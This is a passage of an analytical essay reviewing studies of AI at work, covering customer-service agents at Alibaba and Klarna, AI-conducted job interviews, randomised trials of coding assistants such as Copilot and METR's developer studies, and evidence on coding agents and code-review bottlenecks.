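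Nobody can tell from a customer's first message whether they will lose patience ten minutes later. The chats with unhappy customers are in that row because they went badly, while many of the matched chats went well, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm the agent did. The bias runs the other way for chats the agent finished alone. Those chats went smoothly enough not to set off the alarm, but customers still rated them 0.86 points lower, so the dislike is probably real. The evidence on timing has the same weakness, since the early handovers may have involved easier customers. Alibaba could test the explanation by making the alarm more sensitive in a random half of chats.

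The agent dates from May 2024, and newer models could probably handle far more than 5.8 per cent of chats. Far more customers would then give lower ratings, and staff would have fewer routine chats to practise on.

### Job interviews conducted by an AI

Alibaba's agent handed conversations over to a person partway through, often after something had gone wrong. In a trial in the Philippines, AI instead completed one whole stage of the work and passed the result to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studies PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the outsourcing group Teleperformance. PSG hires customer service staff for large American and European companies, in jobs that pay about $280 to $435 a month.

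Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, the company randomly divided 67,056 applications into three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 applicants choose between them. The AI introduced itself as an AI and used the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and left room for follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

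AI took over one of a recruiter's two tasks, collecting information, while people still did the other, judging it. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from who asked the questions or how recruiters treated the answers.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

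For every thousand applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more people starting work and eight more still employed there a month later. When Jabarian and Henkel asked the company's recruiters to predict the results, 61 per cent thought the AI's interviews would be worse, and 48 per cent thought the people hired through them would be less likely to stay.

Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores, 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, although those applicants did slightly worse on the language test. Recruiters may therefore have been more lenient towards applicants they had not met, but leniency would have let in weaker recruits, who should then have left sooner. Among people who accepted an offer, 60 per cent of those the AI had interviewed were still employed after a month, compared with 57 per cent of the others. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and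 Henkel, 2026), a later version of the paper, also finds no decline in the productivity of those hired.

They think the AI collected better information because it was more consistent. Half of its interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Recruiters more often ended a call early when an applicant didn't meet a requirement. About 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the system failed in 7 per cent of interviews. Applicants found the AI less natural than a person but were as willing to recommend the company. When they could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI, and those who did had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter.

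When AI conducted the interviews, human review became the bottleneck in hiring. AI could interview people at any hour, so among successful applicants the median wait for an interview was shorter. But the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Hiring took 22 days in all, compared with 19 with human interviewers, though chance could just about explain that difference. The layered model leads to the same result when one layer gets faster and nobody adds effort to the next.

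Recruiters also trusted the AI's interviews less. They gave the interview score roughly 30 to 50 per cent less weight when the AI had done the interview, depending on the method of estimation, and gave the language test more. Talking to an applicant may give a recruiter an impression that a transcript doesn't convey, or recruiters may prefer their own work.

The savings depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate roughly, without using the company's accounts, that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages and $6.37 in a high-wage country. They put an AI interview at $1.30 to $3.03, plus $10,000 to set the system up. At Philippine wages, the AI pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and never does at the highest. At high wages, it pays for itself after about 2,000 to 3,000 interviews. These estimates probably overstate the savings because they leave out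 any extra hours recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct. The company had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

Job interviews for call centres suit AI better than many conversations do because the questions are largely fixed, the applicant wants the conversation to succeed, and nobody has to settle anything during the call. Jabarian and Henkel contrast their result with an experiment in which AI was worse than people at persuading debtors to pay. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to hiring many people for structured roles.

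AI can also take over the judging that recruiters kept. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers now widely use algorithms to assess interview answers that applicants record on their own. Where an employer automates both the questioning and the assessment, the recruiter has little left to do except approve the result.

### What companies say about replacing support staff

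Neither Alibaba's experiment nor the one in the Philippines shows how many people the employer needed afterwards. Companies that use AI agents to serve customers change their staffing, and some have publicly described the results, but they choose which figures to publish and rarely have a control group.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reports that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations that month. It also says that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and were as satisfied as they were with human agents.

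The figure of 700 is plausible, but it depends on assumptions. If people had spent 11 minutes on each of those conversations, they would have needed about 420,000 hours. That is a month's work for about 2,600 full-time staff who handle one chat at a time, or for 700 who handle almost four at once. The figure is an estimate of the labour the chats would have taken, so Klarna did not necessarily employ 700 fewer people.

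Equal satisfaction is weaker evidence, because the two groups of customers probably had different problems. An assistant that keeps the easy chats and passes on the hard ones will look good compared with staff who get only the hard ones. At Alibaba, where workers got the AI agent at random and the researchers compared the same kinds of chat, customers rated the AI's chats clearly lower.

Accounts from other companies have the same problem. In an interview in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026), the technology chief of Lunar, a Nordic online bank, said that 80 per cent of customer sessions now end without a person, and that 70 per cent of those get the top satisfaction score, more than when staff answered everything. This compares the sessions the AI could finish with all the sessions staff used to handle, including the difficult ones. A session can also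 end without a person because the customer gave up. On Taobao, 43 per cent of chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, and a count of finished sessions would not show these repeat contacts.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began to recruit freelance agents so that customers could reach a person. It continued to rely on AI, although many people took the hiring as proof that replacing staff with AI had failed. Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". Customer Experience Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two-thirds of inquiries. By November the company said its AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

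Klarna kept the AI's share of the work and tried to improve human service for the remaining customers. This change fits Alibaba's results, in which people mattered most when the AI agent could not finish the task. It also suggests that Klarna had cut human service too far, though the company never published the quality measures behind its decision.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision more completely. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors, and let the staff keep their jobs. The case is small, and union pressure may have mattered as much as the bot's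 performance, but it shows how easily a company without a control group can misjudge how much labour an AI has saved.

Salesforce, an American business software company, made a much larger cut. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people with AI agents. The company said that it had moved hundreds of them to other departments. If Benioff is right, this is substitution on a scale that no experiment has measured, though the company still employs thousands of people in the same work. But Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so it benefits from showing that they work in its own support department. Klarna had investors to impress before it listed its shares in New York in September 2025. Executives can also credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway.

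Public reversals are no more representative than successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often replacement fails. A company that dismisses staff and then quietly hires replacements has no reason to announce it, while a bank that apologises to its union makes the news.

The people who lose work may not appear in a company's staff numbers. One aim of Klarna's freelance scheme was to replace the thousands of support workers it used through outsourcing firms, according to Customer Experience Dive. When a chatbot takes their calls, the jobs disappear at a contractor, often in another country, and Klarna's own headcount stays the same.

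## Randomised trials with programmers

In May and June 2022, 95 freelance programmers agreed to write the same small program, and those who had an AI assistant finished in less than half the time the others took. The assistant was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It is not the Microsoft 365 Copilot that Dillon and colleagues gave to office workers. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub.

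*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* reports a trial that recruited programmers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. The task was to write a basic web server, a program that receives a request and returns the right file or an error message. Programmers had finished when their code passed 12 automatic tests, which they could see but not alter. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 per cent less than the 161 minutes the others took. The trial was small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) was wide, from 21 to 89 per cent. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more.

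Writing a simple web server suits an AI assistant very well. The instructions were about thirty lines long, tests showed whether the program was correct, and the programmers did not have to consider existing code or colleagues. Copilot had also been trained on public code, which contains many similar programs. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the programmers' code.

In 2024 Google gave 96 of its own engineers a more complex task. Those with AI were about 21 per cent faster, again with a wide margin of error, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, finds that every later study of a broader group of programmers has measured a smaller gain than the first study did.

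### Copilot at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which programmers did their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer (one of the hundred largest American companies) had each given Copilot to randomly chosen programmers before others, to decide how widely to adopt it. The researchers measured output by the number of pull requests each programmer completed per week.

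| Company | Programmers | Period when access differed | Effect of use on completed tasks | Standard error | Weight in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 | | +26.08% | 10.3 | |

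The standard error measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the true value. The 95 per cent interval for the combined effect, about two standard errors either way, is roughly 6 to 46 per cent. Each company's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so the manufacturer has only 6 per cent of the weight despite supplying 62 per cent of the programmers. The *Management Science* version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* warns that results vary across the experiments.

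Pull requests are an erratic measure of output. Programmers at Microsoft completed an average of 0.86 a week, and none in 63 per cent of weeks. At Accenture the average was about one every eight weeks. With so much variation, a 25 per cent increase in output would be hard to detect even among nearly 5,000 people.

In all three companies, 30 to 40 per cent of the programmers never tried Copilot, although it was free to them and worked inside the software they already used. Only 8.5 per cent of Microsoft's Copilot group signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5 per cent, but by then the programmers without Copilot were asking for it, and the company ended the trial early. At the manufacturer, every team had access within about six weeks.

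The 26 per cent is therefore the effect of using the tool, and the effect of being offered it was much smaller. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, programmers offered Copilot produced 3.9 per cent more than those who were not, a difference that could be due to chance. Cui and colleagues think the effect of use is now the better guide for managers, because far more programmers have since taken up these tools.

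They also found larger gains among less experienced staff, as studies of writing and customer service had. Programmers who had been at Microsoft for less than the median time raised their output by 27 to 39 per cent, depending on the measure, compared with 8 to 13 per cent for the others, but chance could explain the gap on each measure. The difference in uptake is clearer. Eventually 82 per cent of the newer staff adopted Copilot, compared with 72 per cent of the longer-serving staff, and the newer staff were also more likely to keep using it.

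The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of Copilot users' pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10 per cent relative to the earlier rate. At Accenture, the number of attempts to turn code into a working program nearly doubled, but the share that succeeded fell by 17 per cent. Programmers there may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked.

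Accenture had begun an earlier trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 19,000 employees that month, including 42 per cent of the programmers taking part. Programmers with and without Copilot lost their jobs at similar rates, so the layoffs are not evidence that the tool caused or prevented job losses. Among the 204 who stayed, Copilot users completed an estimated 39 per cent fewer tasks, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. The company had also not kept full records of who used Copilot. Cui and colleagues left this trial out of their main estimate. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26 to 21 per cent.

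### Why experts took longer with AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that AI made programmers slower. They work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Their 16 participants regularly contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, each had worked on their project for five years, and the projects contained more than a million lines of code.

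The programmers listed real bugs and features that they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting their work into more pull requests when they used AI could not inflate the results, as it could have in the company trials.

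The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it increased it by 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists had forecast a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning experts 38 per cent. The programmers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than the tasks themselves. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, participants underestimated the benefit, guessing a gain of 35 per cent when the tool had saved 56 per cent of the time. Programmers' own estimates are therefore unreliable and can be too high or too low.

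This mistake about AI is part of the explanation, because programmers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where METR allowed it, and could have stopped if they noticed that it was wasting their time.

Some algebra shows how expertise and checking could combine to produce a slowdown. Suppose a programmer can write a change unaided in T minutes. Asking the AI costs c minutes of prompting, waiting and checking, and produces usable code with probability p. If it fails, the programmer writes the change anyway. The expected time is then

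c + (1 − p)T,

which is less than T only if c is less than pT.

The METR programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of Cursor's suggestions. At an acceptance rate of 44 per cent, asking the AI for a change that would take an hour by hand saves time on average if prompting and checking take less than 26 minutes. Someone who knows the code well might write the same change in 20 minutes, which lowers the limit to 9 minutes. Knowing the code well reduces the time AI can save, but the programmer still has to read the AI's answer.

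The calculation favours the AI, because the programmers also had to repair the code they accepted. All of them reported modifying AI-generated code, and 56 per cent said they often made major changes. Three-quarters read every line. Screen recordings show that they spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 per cent waiting for it. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, they spent about 11 minutes on review and cleanup and 5 minutes waiting. They spent less time typing and searching, but prompting and idle time used up the time they saved.

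Unwritten knowledge also kept p low. One participant explained that the AI had no information about the data the program would receive, so it could not identify a strange-looking line that had to stay to keep older versions working. Another compared the AI to a new contributor. The AI did better where programmers were newcomers too. One who had never used a particular feature of Git, the system that tracks changes to code, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. The slowdown also seemed larger on tasks that programmers had rated as familiar, though there were too few tasks to be sure.

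These programmers had a great deal of contextual judgement and were responsible for the quality of a widely used project. According to the complement-first reading, AI should help such people most. It didn't replace them, but it didn't make their hours more productive either, so context can protect a job from AI without the worker benefiting from the tool.

The result covers 16 people and models from early 2025. Becker and colleagues say that AI might well speed up work on new projects and unfamiliar code, and that AI agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often build the core of a requested feature alone but left out tests or documentation. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had become strikingly more capable since he took part in February.

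### When programmers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers, with an interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the new ones, the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

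METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because more programmers than before refused to take part. They didn't want to do half their work without AI, and they are probably the people who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more people to refuse.

Among the programmers who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, in case the coin flip assigned it to be done without AI.

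If programmers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most, a trial underestimates the time AI saves, even if the remaining tasks are randomised fairly. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 60 per cent on the other three, or 21.5 per cent overall. If the programmer withholds those three, the trial measures a saving of 5 per cent, which is correct for the tasks submitted but much too low for the programmer's work as a whole.

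The refusals bias the result in the same way if the people who stayed out are the ones AI helps most. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent across the tasks that remained and 12 per cent on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This is some evidence of such bias, because if programmers can tell in advance where AI will help, the tasks they hold back are probably ones where it helps a lot.

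Some programmers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If an agent works for 40 minutes while its user does something else, it is unclear whether the task took 40 minutes or only the five the user spent writing instructions and checking its work.

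METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, but one of its observations suggests they may be too high. Programmers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted. A programmer who uses an agent to build a convenient extra tool in two hours instead of 20 has saved 18 hours only if they would have built it anyway. For tasks they would otherwise have skipped, the time saved overstates the value of the agent's help.

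Trials need a comparison group that works without AI, and fewer programmers are willing to join one. Microsoft lost its comparison group in 2023 because programmers wanted access. By late 2025, programmers were turning down paid work on projects of their own choosing rather than give up AI. One said that working without it was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

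METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each person to work with or without AI throughout. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, as Peng and colleagues did. Participants then couldn't withhold the tasks they want AI for, but a task that suits everyone can't depend on years of experience with one project. The first METR trial was informative because its participants had that experience.

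### How free Copilot changed maintainers' work

Researchers don't need to ask anyone to give up AI if a rule has already decided who gets it. When GitHub began selling Copilot in June 2022, it gave the tool free to maintainers, the people who run open-source projects, if their project ranked high enough on a secret list. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares maintainers just above and just below the cut-off. This is a natural experiment, not a randomised trial, but maintainers could hardly influence which side they fell on because they did not know how the ranking worked. Some of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub.

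Over two years, maintainers who qualified for free Copilot devoted a 5.4 percentage point larger share of their activity to coding and a 10 point smaller share to project management, which includes answering bug reports, reviewing other people's proposed changes and planning. They also asked others for fewer reviews, worked in smaller groups and tried more new projects. The shifts were larger among those with less experience or a smaller following, and they weakened after the first year.

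The size of the effect is hard to believe. Only about 16 per cent of the maintainers near the cut-off who qualified used Copilot in the first year, when the shifts were largest. Project management made up about 40 per cent of activity, so even if all of those users had stopped doing it, the average share would have fallen by only six or seven points, and the estimated fall was ten. Either the maintainers on the two sides of the cut-off differed in some other way or the records missed much of the use. The direction of the shift is more credible, since Hoffmann and colleagues also found it with two other methods.

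If the direction is right, Copilot helped maintainers write code and replaced some of the help they used to get from one another. Maintainers also moved away from reviewing and coordinating, where people should remain important if AI mainly assists workers. Open-source maintainers mostly prefer writing code, and a tool that makes coding easier lets them do more of it. An employer might prefer them to spend the saved time on review. The data cover only the number of actions people took in public projects, so they don't show whether the projects got better.

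### Trials of newer tools

Most of these studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions. Demirer and colleagues found in GitHub's records that agents have raised coding activity several times as much as autocomplete did, so the earlier trials are a poor guide to the effects of agents. Researchers have begun to test agents, and some also measure what users learn.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents made programmers more productive but left them understanding less of the resulting code. The participants used a simplified interface instead of their own tools, which may have affected the result. Anthropic found a similar loss of understanding when it randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI finished only marginally faster and scored 50 per cent on a quiz about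 what they had just used, against 67 per cent for the others, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

The experts in the METR trial could reject bad code because they understood their projects. If programmers learn less about code that an agent writes for them, fewer people will later understand their projects well enough to spot bad code. The support staff in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study still used some of what they had learned from the assistant when it stopped working. This may be because they had to use its suggestions in live conversations, while a programmer can accept code without working through it.

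Understanding also seems to affect how much people get from agents. In a 2026 study of how people use its coding agent, Anthropic found that success depended on how well users understood the problem rather than on whether they had trained as programmers. Experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. The study was not a trial, and people who understand a problem may also choose tasks that suit the agent. The result still differs from the early finding that novices gain most. An autocomplete tool supplies knowledge that a novice lacks, while the user of an agent has to tell it what to build and notice when it has built the wrong thing.

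A much larger trial could test this directly. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company in August 2026, expecting about 5,000 to attend. Some had no AI, some had Copilot with a weaker Claude model, and some had Copilot with both weaker and stronger Claude models. All had two blocks of seven programming tasks to do in one day. The company withdrew everyone's existing AI tools without warning, so employees could not avoid the AI-free group by withholding tasks, as METR's programmers had.

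The employees got a precise written specification in one block and, in the other, the transcript of an interview in which a non-technical colleague described the same requirements informally. Bennett and colleagues predicted that AI would help less with the interviews, because someone has to work out what the colleague wants before coding starts. Both versions contain all the information needed to pass the tests, so the trial measures how well people extract requirements, not how much they benefit from unwritten knowledge.

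The same models also attempted every task alone, so the researchers can compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, which the trials at Microsoft, Accenture and METR could not do. They removed any task that the strongest model solved from the written specification on its first attempt, which makes the trial more likely to show that people add something. The trial also included sales and marketing employees, most of whom could not code, and gave all of them AI. If these employees do nearly as well as the developers, AI will have substituted for much of the developers' coding skill on these tasks. The public registration lists no results yet.

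## What software teams produce after adopting coding agents

Most randomised trials with programmers have tested AI assistants rather than agents, and programmers have become reluctant to join any trial that might make them work without AI. The best evidence on agents so far comes from records of programmers' work before and after they adopted one. Demirer and colleagues built their layered model of software production to explain records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code.

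The records cover each layer of the model, from lines of code through commits and pull requests to releases. The study compares autocomplete, supervised agents that a developer watches and corrects as they work, and autonomous agents that return a finished pull request. Some products, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can work as either kind of agent.

### Much more code, a few more releases

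Coding agents leave traces that show when someone began using them. Claude Code reads a settings file with a distinctive name, and Codex labels the changes it proposes. For autocomplete, Microsoft supplied the dates of 2022 subscriptions to GitHub Copilot, which then had no other features.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year could have been misleading, because many use AI without leaving a public trace, and those who avoid it may be less active in other ways. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimenting had passed.

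| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The study's headline results are these sums, calculated from unrounded figures. Commits rise by about 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent when supervised agents are added, and 180 per cent when autonomous agents are added too, while projects rise by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The totals include 34 percentage points from autonomous agents for commits but nothing for releases, because these agents cannot publish a release themselves and the researchers could not isolate their indirect effect.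 Leaving them out gives a fairer comparison, with about 145 per cent more commits and 30 per cent more releases.

These percentages describe the average developer's gain, not the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent but total commits rise by 11 per cent. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217 per cent more commits and the most active quarter 62 per cent more. Weighting the four quarters by how much they produced lowers the gain from 109 to about 70 per cent. The gap between code written and software released may therefore be narrower for the whole group than for its average member.

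The gain in releases also depends heavily on one product. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, while the estimates for Copilot's supervised agent and for Codex were close to zero. Claude Code may be the better tool, or its early users may have been more skilled.

### Busy periods and the meaning of a release

People often adopt a new tool just before a busy project, when their output would have risen anyway. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. After developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, commits jumped and then mostly fell back. After they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits settled about 23 per cent higher. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23 per cent is a high estimate of the bias, and it is still far below the 109 per cent rise for supervised agents.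 A bias of a few points could matter more for the 10 per cent rise in releases after autocomplete, although the two comparison products had much smaller effects than AI at every stage.

The timing also suggests that the tools, rather than a busy period, caused much of the rise. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits was fairly steady for months, then climbed sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

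Counting releases could understate how much more software people finished. A team that puts twice as many features into its monthly release still publishes one release a month, and many websites are updated continuously without numbered releases. The estimate covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, about a sixth of Claude Code's adopters. The records also cover only public projects, so they miss most of the software companies write for themselves.

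### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, from the autocomplete results alone. Autocomplete affects only the typing of code, so they could treat the 228 per cent rise in lines as a single gain at the bottom layer, A = 3.28. They took the formula for how much of a gain reaches the next layer, applied it five times in succession, and searched for the values of θ and σ that best matched the observed increases. The best fit was θ of about 0.75 and σ of about 0.25. The right-hand column below shows the formula's best fit when σ is fixed at 1, the boundary between complements and substitutes.

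| Increase with autocomplete | Observed | Model with σ = 0.25 | Model with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 69% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 2% |

The observed figures follow the pattern expected of complements, with most of the gain lost at the first step. But the case against σ = 1 rests mainly on the last two rows, where the numbers are small. The steep first step could occur even without a human bottleneck, because someone who writes three times as many lines in the same file has changed no more files. The stages are also less orderly than the model assumes, since a single commit can change dozens of files.

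The estimate of 0.25 describes a tool from 2022. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same two values to supervised agents, the model predicted only about a third of the actual increases in files, commits and pull requests. They conclude that agents do some of the work at those later stages, so the bottleneck moves to stages closer to the finished product as the tools improve. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much human effort the newest agents need.

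### More apps without more use

If programmers finish more software, customers should see more of it. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google's Play Store fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New products on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not increase.

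People did not use more new software. First-three-month ratings or downloads for each month's new releases stayed flat in Apple's and Google's app stores and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent.

Those figures are still consistent with some benefit. If the number of new apps doubled while the share that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, about a third more apps would have found a small audience. An app written for a family or a club can also be useful without collecting ratings. But total use did not grow, so users mostly spread the same attention over more products.

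Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell which is right. One is that human work such as testing and polishing still limits quality, so AI adds mostly weak apps. The other is that the apps are as good as before, but people have limited time and look at a limited number of search results. If human work is the bottleneck, firms gain by employing more people to do it. If customers already have enough apps, demand is inelastic in Bessen's sense, and a programmer who produces more leaves less for others to do.

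### Finished work inside companies

Consumer attention matters much less for software that companies build to their own plans. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised pull requests by 23 per cent. The number of finished tasks did not clearly rise, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12 per cent. A shortage of users cannot explain the gap, because a task counts as finished once its code is running, whether or not customers like the result. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that tasks had become larger.

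An update in November 2026 added data up to August and changed the sample to 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that pull requests were now up by 35.7 per cent and finished tasks by 13.7 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56 per cent, and reviewers wrote 39 per cent more comments on each change. Bug reports did not clearly increase.

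Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut the labour they spent on coding by 23 per cent and increased the labour they spent on review by 43 per cent. AI substituted for people in coding and made their work more valuable in review. Reviewers were mostly not interchangeable, because people who already knew the code did 83 per cent of the reviews, compared with 17 per cent under random assignment. This fits the view that firms still need people because they know a particular project.

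A company that adopts coding agents may not keep all its developers. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer, whose study finds strong complementarity, advises companies to make teams smaller first and then move people or money to the later stages of development. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 58 per cent by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341 per cent if review accelerates as fast as coding.

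### A company that ordered its output to double

One company that sells a customer support platform tried to remove the bottleneck in code review by handing much of the review to AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests merged per person, and the company paid for AI tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

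The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46 per cent to each developer's own use of AI, after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. Some of those shared changes, such as better models, may also have come from AI, so its full effect is between a 1.5-fold and a 2.1-fold increase. With a stricter method that compares adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the average gain from adoption is about 14 per cent, which could be due to chance. The rise was 44 per cent in newer projects and 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. That fits METR's trial, in which experts on large, mature projects got no faster.

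The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase in output.

Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the order | April 2026 |
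|---|---|---|
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The company had three times as many pull requests as before, and the share that got a human comment fell by about half, so people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many changes. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on almost the same number as before. People would have had to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they did to keep the old share. The company did not get faster at careful review, and AI took over the reviewing that people had no time for.

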